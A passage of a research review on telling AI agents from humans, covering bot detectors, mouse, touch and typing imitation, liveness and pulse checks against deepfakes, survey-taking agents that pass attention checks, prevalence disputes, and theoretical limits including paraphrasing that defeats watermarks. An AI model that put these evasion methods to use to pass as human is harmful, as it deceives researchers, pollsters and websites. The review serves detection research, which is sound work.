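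They then retrained detectors with "agent" as a third label beside "human" and "bot". In 30 runs with three types of detector, the retrained detectors caught every agent and turned away only about 1% of people. The researchers attribute the improvement to the third label, but they acknowledge that a two-label detector would also catch agents if its training data included them as bots. The improvement may therefore have come from including agents in the training data, rather than from giving them their own label.

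Existing commercial protection can be weaker than either set of laboratory results. When Wang and colleagues switched on the free bot controls from Cloudflare, a website security company, six of their seven agents still completed the tasks. The seventh, Manus, probably failed because it identifies itself. Roundtable reports that reCAPTCHA v3 gave OpenAI's Operator a high score for being human even though Operator clicked the exact centre of buttons, but this too is a claim by a company with a rival product.

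### Paths and delays made to look human

An agent that imitates a person's movements can still be detected if the software that carries them out leaves its own traces. Choudhary and colleagues had agents use computer-generated mouse paths and then recordings of real people's paths. Their three-label detector caught all 524 sessions with the recorded paths, so it probably mistakes such agents for humans in less than about 0.6% of sessions.

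The detector succeeded because the agents controlled the browser through automation software, which does not produce the full stream of events that a physical mouse does. The researchers had also designed features to detect a language model's rhythm of pausing to process and then acting in a burst, but the detector still caught every agent when they removed all of these features. It was therefore detecting the automation software, and might miss an agent that controlled the computer in another way, which the researchers did not test. All the human sessions came from a separate collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, so other differences between the two sets of recordings could have helped the detector, although detection remained perfect without the features most closely tied to the task.

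On phones, simple rules fail much sooner than trained classifiers. For *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), Zhu, Zheng and colleagues recorded people and agents using 21 apps. The agents swiped in nearly straight lines, their taps lasted almost no time, and some paused for 50 to 80 seconds between actions. The researchers then made the agents' swipes, taps and pauses more humanlike. The table gives the range of detection accuracy across five groups of apps, where 50% is guessing.

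| Detector | Unmodified agents | Agents imitating people |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on length of taps | 98–100% | 61–63% |
| Rule based on time between actions | 80–92% | 50–60% |
| Support vector machine, using 24 features of swipes | 98–99% | 88–almost 100% |
| XGBoost, using the same features | 99.5–100% | 95–100% |

Agents could easily imitate the shape of a swipe, but where it ended was harder to imitate, because an agent aims for the middle of a button and may miss if it scatters its touches as people do. Long pauses were also hard to hide without affecting the task, though faster models would have shorter ones. When the agents filled the pauses with extra actions, their success rate fell in four of the five groups of apps, and from 75% to 15% in trip planning. The extra actions sometimes changed what was on the screen, so the agent's plan no longer fitted.

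Typing tests offer less protection when they use only rhythm. In *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, Condrey (2026) compared how much the gaps between keystrokes varied for people and for a program trained on human typing. At a threshold that rejected 16% of people, 59% of the program's attempts passed.

Roundtable argues that imitating the full range of human behaviour would cost attackers too much to be worthwhile. However, imitating one part of it can take little computation. The typing program that Condrey tested took about 30 minutes to train on a consumer graphics processor.

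### Eye movements

In biometrics, liveness detection means checking that a face or finger belongs to a living person and is not a photograph or a copy. Early versions looked for blinks or head movements. *Deep convolutional neural networks for face and iris presentation attack detection* (2020) points out that a replayed video easily fools them, since it contains the same blinks. One answer is to set a challenge that an old recording cannot meet, such as following a dot that moves unpredictably. In the survey *Presentation Attack Detection Methods based on Gaze Tracking and Pupil Dynamic*, Nourmohammadi Khiarak (2021) judged such challenges more secure than other contactless methods.

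The eye also moves too fast for ordinary video to capture in detail. A saccade, the eye's jump from one point to another, typically lasts 20 to 80 milliseconds. At 50 frames a second, a 40-millisecond saccade fills only about two frames. In *Event-based Liveness Detection using Temporal Ocular Dynamics*, Mastropasqua, Bugueno-Cordova and colleagues (2026) used an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel with microsecond resolution. When such a camera films a video played on a screen, many of the changes arrive in steps that match the video's frames.

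The best classifier tested accepted 4.2% of replays and rejected 5.1% of live recordings, so a live recording was about 23 times as likely as a replay to be accepted. With only 100 milliseconds of data, the error rates rose to 6.9% and 8.1%. A classifier that used frames from an ordinary camera accepted 8.2% of replays and rejected 7.6% of live recordings.

These rates come from 17 young adults, of whom only three or four were in the test group. The live recordings came from an existing collection, while Mastropasqua and colleagues made the replays later with one type of screen, so the classifier may have learned differences in lighting as well as in eye movement. They acknowledge that another screen could remove some of the signs they found. They propose asking the user to make an eye movement but did not test the complete procedure. They also did not test AI-generated faces, which might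 respond to such a request in real time.

### A pulse in the face

Blood absorbs more light than the tissue around it, so a person's skin changes colour slightly with each heartbeat. Software can recover the pulse from an ordinary video by averaging these changes across the face, after correcting for movement. This works best with steady light, little compression and at least ten seconds of video. Researchers once thought that deepfakes (videos in which AI has altered or replaced a face) lost this signal and could be detected by the missing pulse.

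In 2025, researchers in Berlin showed that a deepfake video can contain a real person's pulse. They filmed 12 people in a studio, measured the heartbeats of some of them with electrodes or a skin sensor, and used two methods to put other faces on the people in the videos. The pulse in a deepfake followed that of the "driver", the person whose movements and expressions the new face copied. Software that estimated heart rate from the videos was off by an average of 1.8 beats a minute for the genuine videos, and by 1.9 and 3.2 for the two kinds of deepfake.

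The pulse had therefore come from a living person. If someone wears another person's face in a live video call, a pulse test that accepts the caller is right that a human is present and wrong only about who it is. A face that no person is controlling would need a pulse from another source, but other researchers have already built systems that add one to synthetic faces.

Detectors can instead measure how blood flow varies across the face, since a fake may have a realistic average but an unrealistic pattern. The Berlin group's first attempt had an AUC of 0.87, a result the group described as preliminary. Under the same assumptions as for the cognitive tasks, a threshold that rejects 5% of real videos would accept about half of the fakes.

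### Brain recordings

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that large groups of brain cells produce when they are active together. Blinks and jaw muscles produce much larger signals, and the brain's response to a single event is hard to see against its background activity. Researchers therefore usually repeat the event many times and average the recordings.

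A tester could use this method as a challenge by flashing the screen at random moments and checking for a response a fraction of a second after each flash. An old recording would fail because its responses would come at the wrong times, but a program that knew when the screen had flashed could generate a suitable wave each time. EEG seems to have no established error rates as a remote test for humanness, and few website visitors wear EEG electrodes.

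### Whether the data came from a body

A website receives only data that are supposed to describe a hand, an eye or a brain, and an impostor can falsify those data in two ways. One is to put something in front of a genuine sensor, such as a screen showing a face. The other is to bypass the sensor and send invented data. Mastropasqua and colleagues tested only attacks that used a screen, so their error rates don't cover fabricated recordings sent straight to the server.

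The same problem affects mouse and keystroke tests. Condrey notes that typing tests assume, among other things, that the browser records keystrokes faithfully and that no other software changes them. The website cannot easily check either assumption, because the visitor controls the computer. Zhu and colleagues prove that detection is also limited by how much the touch data from agents and people differ. If an agent could send data with the same distribution as people's, every record would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and no detector could do better than guessing.

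More sensitive measurement, such as a camera that records every microsecond, makes it harder to fake a signal in front of the sensor, but it does not stop someone who can replace the sensor's output. The manufacturer could build a secret key into the sensor so that it signs each reading, which would be a form of proof by origin. A valid signature would show that the reading came from that device, provided nobody had extracted the key. The tester would still need a liveness test to detect a screen in front of the sensor.

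A supervised laboratory can provide a stronger guarantee that the signal comes from the participant, because a researcher attaches the electrodes and watches the signal arrive. But a researcher who can see the participant hardly needs an EEG to know that a human is present. Remote observers could learn the most from a brain signal, but they usually have the least reason to trust it.

### A living person with a machine's answers

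Even a genuine signal from a trusted sensor can show only that a person is present, not that the person came up with the answers. In delegation, a real person passes on a machine's answers. Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, examined 34 sessions in which people typed out essays that a language model had written. A typing test designed to detect AI text accepted all 34, because a person had pressed the keys.

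The same problem would arise with an EEG. It might show that a survey respondent was awake and paying attention to the screen, but that would also be true of a respondent carefully copying a model's answer. The pollster would know that a living person had sent the answer, but not whether it was that person's opinion.

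## How detectors perform in real populations

Researchers who test a detector in a laboratory know which participants are human, but a company running a live survey does not. Its count of flagged respondents therefore includes false alarms and omits every agent that passed as human. Online surveys illustrate the problem. One researcher has shown that an agent can pass the usual checks, while others have looked for such agents and found very few.

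### An agent built to take surveys

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys on its own. Software reads each page, transcribes any audio and describes any pictures, and a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini) chooses the answer. Each simulated respondent has a randomly drawn profile that includes age, education, income and party, and the model considers this profile and all earlier answers at every question. So a simulated 88-year-old with three children reported spending no time at children's sports events. The software then enters the answer with pauses for reading, mouse movements, and typing that includes mistakes and corrections.

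Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, gave the program 20 attention checks from published papers, 300 times each. It made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. It also never claimed an absurd experience, such as having been elected president. Westwood also tested it with "reverse shibboleths", which are requests for something that is easy for a model but hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code. The program declined 97.7% of these requests. That result is less surprising than the first, because Westwood had refined the model's instructions on questions of this kind.

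The imitation had flaws. The simulated respondents correctly named 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood concedes is more than typical people would name. They also never agreed with two of the statements on a scale measuring appetite for chaos, whatever their profile. A researcher who compared many respondents might notice such patterns, but the standard checks test one respondent at a time.

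Westwood examined seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, which averaged 1,599 respondents. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents, or about 0.6% to 3% of an average sample, would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead.

However, Westwood's program did not have to join a commercial panel. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman calls this the difference between robbing a piggy bank and robbing a bank vault. Litman co-founded CloudResearch, which supplies survey participants.

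### How many agents turn up

To measure how often agents take real surveys, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, recruited 5,200 respondents. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* gives the breakdown. The detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. (The study's abstract counts the suppliers differently, as 13 samples from ten platforms, and gives a range of 11–16% for MTurk.)

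Most of the flagged responses were inconsistent and showed little comprehension, whereas language-model agents that the researchers ran through the same survey outperformed people on nearly every measure. Gordon and colleagues therefore think most of the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts.

The detector belongs to Prolific, the recruitment company where Andrew Gordon works, and looks for signs of an automated browser. *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) describes how the company tested it against other methods. Five agents, including one that Prolific's engineers had built to avoid detection, each took a survey 25 times. The human participants came from the Prolific users with the highest approval ratings. According to Retraction Watch, the detector made no errors on 125 surveys taken by agents and 124 taken by people. The table shows how the other methods performed.

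| Method | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's detector | 0% | 0% |
| reCAPTCHA score, threshold 0.9 | 4% | 7% |
| Mouse tracking | 6% | 4% |
| Three visual-illusion traps | 0% | 29% |
| Reverse shibboleths | 53% | 31% |
| Attention checks | 68% | 14% |
| Consistency checks | 70% | 15% |

The illusion traps turned away 29% of people here, whereas similar "cognitive traps" in the earlier study flagged only 4.1%. Error rates from one survey are therefore a poor guide to those in another, even for checks of the same kind.

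### What a flag rate can show

A detector that wrongly rejects none of 124 people may still have a false rejection rate as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. If the true rate is r, the chance of making no errors on 124 people is (1 − r)<sup>124</sup>, which falls to 5% when r is about 2.4%.

If the detector wrongly flagged 2.4% of people, it would flag about 115 in a sample of 4,800 people and no agents. The prevalence study flagged fewer than 48 of the responses from outside MTurk, a rate under 1%. All of these could have come from people, so the result is compatible with no AI respondents. The low rate also suggests that the detector rejects very few people on those platforms, since nearly every false rejection would add to the count.

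On MTurk, however, a 2.4% false rejection rate would explain only about 10 of the 64 rejected responses (16% of 400). The rest must have another cause, such as scripts or people whose browsers or habits differ from those of Prolific's best-rated users.

The flag rate says much less about the highest number of agents that could have been present. It depends on three quantities:

share flagged = base rate × (1 − false acceptance rate) + (1 − base rate) × false rejection rate

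Suppose a detector flags 1% of respondents and never flags a human. Agents then make up 1% of respondents if the detector catches all of them, but 10% if it misses nine in ten. The flagged responses can't show which is true, because they don't include the agents the detector missed.

The 125 surveys by agents are only limited evidence that the detector works on agents in general, because they came from five programs. If the detector always catches some kinds of agent and always misses others, then catching all five would be compatible with missing up to 45% of the kinds in use, at 95% confidence, even if the five were a random sample of those kinds. They were not a random sample, because the company chose four well-known products and built the fifth itself.

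### The dispute over the evidence

Westwood told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders cannot verify it, because the company has not given them access to the detector. Prolific funded the study, two of its authors work there and a third used to advise the company. The academic authors said Prolific did not pay them. The study did not favour Prolific's detection record over its rivals', since every platform except MTurk had a rate of 1% or less. But Prolific also advertises its detector as a reason to use its participants.

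*The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter by Prolific's chief executive, backs the detector by promising customers twice the cost of any response in which an AI agent is detected. This gives Prolific a reason to keep out agents that customers can recognise, but the company pays nothing when an agent goes unnoticed. Independent tests against determined opponents would provide better evidence, but *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) found that platforms' defences had not yet faced any such tests.

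In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) complain in turn that Westwood has withheld the program's code, so nobody can check the central result. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply in May 2026, and they released it themselves. Gordon is a co-author, and David Rothschild is a former adviser to Prolific.

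Both complaints about secrecy are fair, because others cannot run the program behind Westwood's pass rate or try to evade the detector behind Prolific's prevalence figures. Releasing either could help people cheat, but trusted researchers could test both without making them public.

Rothschild and colleagues mainly argue that Westwood treats three situations as one: a person asking a language model for help with an answer, a person sending an agent a link and letting it complete the survey, and an agent operating on a platform without human involvement. They say Westwood demonstrated only the second. In the third, an agent would need a credible account history and would have to get past checks that compare its behaviour across many surveys and with other accounts.

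A platform's knowledge of its members makes large-scale fraud with invented people harder than Westwood's experiment might suggest, which is a good reason not to treat 99.8% as the rate at which agents would get past a platform. That knowledge does little to stop a member from delegating a survey to an agent, because a real account holder already has a genuine identity and history. The store manager in Velez's example would pass the identity check and then hand the survey to an agent.

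### Comparing platforms with known humans

Zhang and colleagues ran a more open test, publishing their materials and data. They tried 12 checks on agents and on people who took the survey in person, then kept five. Each of the seven they rejected either caught fewer than 5% of the commercial agents or wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people. Without the in-person group, a researcher could have mistaken those people for bots.

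The five checks together flagged 6.0% of respondents on Prolific and 41.0% on MTurk, compared with 2.4% of the in-person group. Rates on the other five platforms ranged from 8.6% to 19.6%. If the checks catch every agent and human participants online are falsely flagged at the same rate as the in-person group, the formula above gives a base rate of agents of about 4% on Prolific and 40% on MTurk.

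Both estimates could be too high. The in-person participants had research assistants nearby, while people at home could look up answers or paste text, which can trigger the checks. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was also not statistically significant. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) describe significant penetration by AI bots on all the major platforms. That is plausible for MTurk, but the Prolific figure does not establish it for Prolific.

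The two prevalence studies also disagree about MTurk, where Zhang and colleagues flagged 41% of respondents and Gordon's study flagged 11–16%. Zhang and colleagues' typing check alone flagged 37%. It flags unusual pasting as well as mechanical typing, so it may have caught people pasting chatbot answers, which Prolific's search for automated browsers could miss. The high approval ratings of Gordon's participants may also explain part of the difference.

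Flagged respondents could change a survey's findings. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. MTurk respondents gave an average rating of 2.33, against 0.86 for the in-person group. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a check, the MTurk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. The higher ratings may still have come from people, since those who use AI on surveys probably also find it more acceptable.

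*Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a separate study by Can Çelebi, Christine Exley and colleagues, also supports a low rate of agents on Prolific. In the study, 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video attention check, while agents passed it in only 17% of 240 runs. Even if every real person passed, agents like those tested could make up at most about 2.4% of the respondents. As with Prolific's detector, this limit does not apply to more capable agents.

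The cost of evading detection may not protect surveys for long. Zhang and colleagues' undetected agent cost $6.23 per survey, but *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reports costs of about 5 cents per run for Browser Use, 50 cents for Perplexity's Comet and $1.81 for Manus. Zhang and colleagues' checks caught Comet and Manus every time these agents worked alone, so neither could yet replace the more expensive agent. But Tchernichovski and Jacoby point out that the cost of running agents has been falling fast.

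### People who hand over part of the work

Most AI involvement in surveys may come from people using chatbots rather than from agents working alone. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla et al., 2025 version) calls the first "partial LLM mediation" and the second "full LLM delegation". Partial mediation can make different people's answers more alike, and full delegation could let one person enter many studies at once.

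Rilla and colleagues add a third effect, "spillover", in which people behave differently because they expect AI to be involved. For example, someone playing a trust game may cooperate less if they suspect their partner is a chatbot. A detector cannot remove this effect by excluding non-human answers, because the affected answers come from real people.

In their own study, the estimate depended heavily on the check. In a pilot on Prolific, 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. Some of the answers had clearly come from a language model, but participants may copy and paste for other reasons. In the main study, the researchers blocked pasting, and 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste anyway. Another 2.7% had a reCAPTCHA score below 0.7, and 1.6% wrote the word "hazelnut", as instructed by white text that people could not see. Only 2 of the 16 participants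 who wrote "hazelnut" also had a low reCAPTCHA score. A few participants who passed these checks gave identical nonsensical answers.

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, used chat histories to study AI help instead of inferring it from the answers. They obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly and matched them with the times of 712,930 submissions those people had made on Prolific. They then used a language model to classify whether ChatGPT had helped with an answer in the conversations that overlapped with a study. Its classifications agreed fairly well with those of human readers on a sample of 100 submissions.

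68% of these people had used ChatGPT at least once, but they had used it for only 1% of their submissions. Just 21 people accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. The rate showed no clear trend from December 2022 to February 2026. These figures help explain why published estimates differ so much. In a survey described by Stanford's business school, about a third of some 800 Prolific participants said they had used a language model on open-ended questions. That figure counts people who have ever done so, while a researcher usually needs to know how many answers in a particular study are affected.

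The 1% figure could be too low, because three quarters of the participants also used other AI services more than once a month, and Sehgal and colleagues could not see those conversations. It could also be too high, because people who use ChatGPT every week probably get more help from it than the average Prolific participant does. The researchers also could not see the final answers, so they did not know whether participants had used ChatGPT's suggestions.

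Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, about the same rate as for the others, so their ordinary review did almost nothing to catch AI use. They approved all 60 assisted submissions to studies whose visible instructions banned AI. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers examines only free text, but about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers. Gordon reports a false rejection rate of 0.6% for that detector. If 1% of free-text answers involved AI, the detector would be right about at most 63% of the answers it flagged, even if it caught all of the AI-assisted ones.

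### Paid people who look like bots

In 2022, two researchers concluded that fewer than 3% of the responses in their MTurk sample came from real people. According to the Association for Psychological Science, other psychologists objected that the pair had treated failed attention checks as proof of a bot and had counted people who never finished. Justin Sulik, one of the critics and a co-author of Gordon's prevalence study, says that even attentive people have lapses, especially in a long, boring and badly paid survey.

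Litman and colleagues investigated who was behind such responses. They showed pictures of objects that have different names in American and Indian English to MTurk workers with a record of poor data. In 96% of cases, the workers gave the Indian name, such as "brinjal" for an eggplant. They also guessed a lower height for Mount Everest after seeing a low number, as people usually do. When the researchers invited suspicious respondents to video interviews, they met real people, many of whom spoke little English. The researchers also found groups that shared advice on getting into surveys and sold MTurk accounts.

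These people were human, but many were lying about who they were, so a pollster would still want to exclude them. A detector that mislabelled them as bots would help clean the data, but researchers who used its flags to estimate the number of bots would wrongly include these people. Litman's studies ran from 2018 to 2023, and a fraudster who struggled with English then can now ask a language model for fluent answers. CloudResearch sells tools against survey fraud, so Litman, like Gordon, has a commercial interest in the subject.

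*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) shows how widely flag rates can vary within one sample. The Pew Research Center surveyed 11,114 US adults in November 2024 and applied three screening methods. Four trap questions, including one about visiting the International Space Station, flagged 18%. CloudResearch's automated screening flagged nearly half. Matching names and addresses with a database of registered voters would have removed 64%.

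Pew could not determine which respondents were genuine, so it checked whether screening reduced signs of careless answering. Before screening, 7% of respondents said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 questions, which hardly any honest person would do. The share fell to 1% after screening with the trap questions but rose to 12% after voter matching. The trap questions were useful against people who agree to everything, but Westwood's program would have passed similar questions because it never claimed an impossible experience.

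Older checks also miss much of the fraud. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* describes a statewide survey in California that received 1.4 fraudulent responses for every valid one. Comparing each respondent's age with their year of birth, asked at opposite ends of the survey, caught one fraudulent response in five. Looking for duplicate internet addresses caught one in ten. Even the two best methods together missed about a quarter of the fraudulent responses. Without screening, the researchers would have concluded that families waited less time to see children's specialists than they did.

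### Bot scores on social media

Researchers studying social networks also often don't know which accounts are human, and they relied on a detector for years before examining its errors closely. Its designers at Indiana University trained the detector, Botometer, on Twitter accounts that people had labelled as human or bot, then measured how well it classified labelled accounts held out of training. This test shows whether Botometer can reproduce the labels, but not whether the labels are right or whether the labelled accounts represent those in a new political debate.

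Rauchfleisch and Kaiser tested Botometer over three months on 4,134 English and German accounts whose status they considered known. Its scores were less accurate in German, and some accounts' scores changed enough to cross a threshold, so the same account could be classified as human one week and as a bot another. Gallwitz and Kreil failed to find real bots among flagged accounts. Both criticisms concern research from Twitter's earlier years, so they are reasons to interpret flags cautiously but don't measure how well current detectors perform. In 2023, Twitter ended the free data access that Botometer depended on.

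Language models have since made detectors more likely to mistake bots for humans. In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described a network of 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts. They found it because some accounts had accidentally posted the model's refusals, which begin with phrases such as "as an AI language model". Detectors of AI-written text could not reliably separate these accounts from human ones, although the accounts could be identified as a group by how they interacted. The search would have missed a network whose operator deleted the refusals, so the size of this one is weak evidence of how many others existed.

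### Who is wrongly flagged

An average false rejection rate can hide large differences between groups. In 2023, *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* compared seven detectors of AI-written text. According to the encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence content detection*, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of essays by non-native speakers. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary.

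Detectors have improved since then. The University of Chicago's business school describes a later test in which three commercial detectors wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of human texts. But if non-native speakers wrote 2% of the human texts in a test, a detector could flag 30% of theirs and none of the others, and still wrongly flag only 0.6% overall. A low overall rate is therefore reassuring only for groups that make up a large part of the test.

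A similar concern applies to Prolific's result, because its 124 human participants were experienced users with excellent ratings. The result may not apply to newcomers, or to disabled people whose software controls the browser for them. People who struggle to write may also be more likely to fail for using AI, since the most common reason respondents gave for using it in the survey reported by Stanford GSB was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. Rejecting their answers would leave a sample of people who find writing easier.

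Flag rates alone can't show which groups a detector wrongly rejects more often. In the Pew survey, the trap questions flagged self-identified Hispanic respondents 22 percentage points more often than white respondents, and the automated screening flagged them 19 points more often. Mercer attributes this to respondents who falsely claim to be Hispanic, often to qualify for surveys. To compare false rejection rates between groups, a researcher needs people whose identity is known independently of their answers, as in the comparison of essays.

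Asking respondents to prove who they are can also exclude honest people. About half of Pew's respondents refused to give their name and address. Only 3% of those who refused said "yes" to at least 10 of the 15 questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed. The people whom voter matching rejected for protecting their privacy were therefore more likely to be answering honestly. Tchernichovski and Jacoby expect strict identity checks to drive away undocumented workers and political minorities in particular. Online surveys had made these groups' views easier to collect.

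## Limits of behavioural tests, and proof by origin

When an impostor passes a test, the test's designers can record a new kind of data or set a different task. But the error rates of any test have a lower limit, which depends on how much human and non-human behaviour differ.

### How far two kinds of behaviour overlap

The total variation distance (TV) measures that difference. Suppose a survey asks people to name their country's most important problem, and the tester records only the length of each answer. The figures in the table are invented.

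| Length of answer | Humans | Agents | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few words | 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| One sentence | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| A paragraph | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

TV is half the sum of the differences, or 0.3 here. It is also the largest gap between the human and agent percentages for any set of answers. It ranges from 0, when people and agents give each answer equally often, to 1, when they never give the same answer.

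A test that accepts only answers of a few words rejects 50% of people and accepts 20% of agents, so its error rates add up to 70%. If it accepts single sentences too, it rejects 20% of people and accepts 50% of agents, which is again 70%. No rule based on length can do better:

false acceptance rate + false rejection rate = 1 − (share of humans accepted − share of agents accepted) ≥ 1 − TV

The inequality holds because TV is the largest value the difference in brackets can take. A test reaches the limit if it accepts every answer with a likelihood ratio above 1 and rejects the rest.

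A test with 5% false acceptances and 5% false rejections is therefore possible only if TV is at least 0.9. A detector's success also sets a minimum for TV. GPTZero correctly labelled 77% of single conversations from Jones and Bergen's experiment. If half of those conversations were human, its two error rates added up to 46%, so TV was at least 0.54.

### The dispute over AI-written text

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, used this limit to argue that detecting AI-written text will become harder as models improve. They proved that for any detector:

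AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI-written text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUC above 0.68. A university could catch 90% of AI-written essays while falsely accusing 1% of honest students only if the TV were at least 0.89.

The theorem doesn't determine how large TV is. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and their evidence comes from small models. In one experiment, they trained simple neural networks on an artificial language with texts only three symbols long, so that they could calculate TV exactly. Larger networks came closer to the original language. In another, they compared web text with the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. There are too many possible texts to count, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups. The estimated TV fell as the models grew.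 But grouping words can hide differences, so the larger models may still have differed from people in ways that could not be detected this way.

Zhao and colleagues' results with newer models only loosely fit the assumption. If their simple classifier was as accurate on human answers as on AI ones, the total variation distance (TV) between the two was at least 0.97 for GPT-4 and 0.85 for GPT-5. GPT-5 may have been closer to people, but it was still easy to tell apart from them when nobody had asked it to pass as human.

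An operator can also disguise a model's text. Sadasivan and colleagues had a second model repeatedly rewrite AI-written passages of about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). Some passages carried a watermark, a hidden preference for certain words that a developer builds into a model to make its text easier to detect. At a false rejection rate of 1%, rewriting cut the watermark detector's success rate from 99.3% to 9.7%.

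For detectors that rely on how predictable a text is, the AUC fell from 0.965 to 0.252, so they usually scored the rewritten machine text as more human than real human text. Reversing their scores would have given an AUC of 0.748, which is possible only if the total variation distance (TV) between the two kinds of text was at least 0.29. The rewritten text therefore evaded the detectors but still differed statistically from human writing.

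Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that a tester often has more than one text from the same source. In the invented survey, one answer gives a TV of 0.3, and two independent answers give 0.39. With about 20 answers, both error rates fall to roughly 5%. The number needed grows with 1/TV², so if the differences in the table were ten times smaller, the tester would need about 2,000 answers. A tester with enough independent samples can always tell the two distributions apart, unless they are identical.

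Chakraborty and colleagues also tested this with real text. A simple classifier's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it classified pairs of passages from the same source instead of single passages. If the scores were normally distributed and each passage were equally informative, a second passage would raise the AUC only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably contributed to the gain.

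The two mathematical results are compatible. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) criticises the first for ignoring the number and length of the texts available. But the first result's formula also applies to collections of texts, and the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is larger for a thousand posts than for one. As the difference in each text shrinks, testers need more text to detect it. They can often collect enough from a social media account with thousands of posts, but not from a student who hands in one essay or a survey respondent who writes three sentences.

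The answer also depends on whether each new text adds new evidence. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their theorem to related texts, such as sentences on the same topic, and find that the tester needs more of them than of unrelated texts.

Differences between people create a harder problem. A long record of one person's posts mainly shows that person's habits. An agent might copy a real person who always writes short, grumpy messages without commas. After enough posts, the tester will know that the account writes this way, but some people do too, so further posts like these provide little evidence of whether it is human. More samples help only if the agent's record as a whole differs from the records that people produce.

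Finally, both theorems describe the best possible detector, which knows exactly how often people and agents produce each text. A real tester has to estimate these frequencies, and the operator can switch to another model before the tester has collected enough examples.

### Many attempts at one test

An operator who needs only one success can keep trying. If each independent attempt passes with probability p, the chance of at least one pass in n attempts is:

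1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A test with a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, far lower than most tests in earlier sections achieved, gives an agent a 63% chance of passing at least once in a thousand attempts and a 99.3% chance in five thousand. At five cents per run, the lowest reported cost for a browser agent, five thousand attempts would cost $250.

Attempts are rarely independent. An agent that makes the same mistake every time will fail every time, so the formula can overstate the danger from a single program. It can also understate the danger, because an operator can vary the agent and learn from each result.

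Secret or freshly generated tasks make it harder to prepare a model for the test. When Rmus and colleagues trained models on one psychological task and tested them on another, the models passed as human only about a fifth of the time. But at that rate, ten independent attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one pass.

Longer observation can raise TV, because a longer record contains everything in a shorter one. But it takes more of people's time and requires the tester to record more of what they do. A website might reasonably watch a customer's account for months, but a pollster has only a few minutes with each respondent.

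The most direct defence is to limit attempts. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing, three attempts give an operator only a 0.3% chance. But the website must recognise returning visitors, and an operator with 1,667 accounts can still make about 5,000 attempts. The limit therefore works only if accounts are scarce, which a behavioural test cannot ensure.

### A perfect simulation

Suppose a computer simulates a woman called Maria, and in any situation the simulation gives each possible response, including pauses and mistakes, with the same probability as she would. The total variation distance (TV) between her behaviour and the simulation's is then 0, however long the tester watches. A behavioural test that accepts Maria 95% of the time will also accept the simulation 95% of the time, and her closest friends would be no better than strangers at telling the two apart by their behaviour.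 These results follow from how the example defines the simulation.

The example assumes that the simulation can supply everything the tester records. A typed interview requires only text and timing, but a video call would require a convincing face, and a handshake would require a body.

No such simulation exists. Chakraborty and colleagues think it would be very hard for a model to match human writing exactly, because people are so diverse. But an impostor only has to match one possible person. If a simulation of Maria were slightly more impatient than she is, her husband might notice, but a stranger would just see a slightly impatient woman.

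The remaining difference between Maria and a perfect simulation is that her answers come from a living brain and the simulation's come from a computer. Proof by origin relies on evidence of that source instead of the behaviour itself. One example of such evidence is a signed reading from a trusted sensor. Some value-learning designs are also meant to identify their user by causal history.

### How a personhood credential works

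A personhood credential is a digital certificate showing that its holder was once verified as a person, ideally without revealing which person. Adler and colleagues base the idea on their claim that AI in 2024 could neither pass as a person offline nor break the best cryptography. Both limits could change. If someone found an efficient way to solve the mathematical problem behind a credential, the issuer would have to replace the credential with one based on a different problem.

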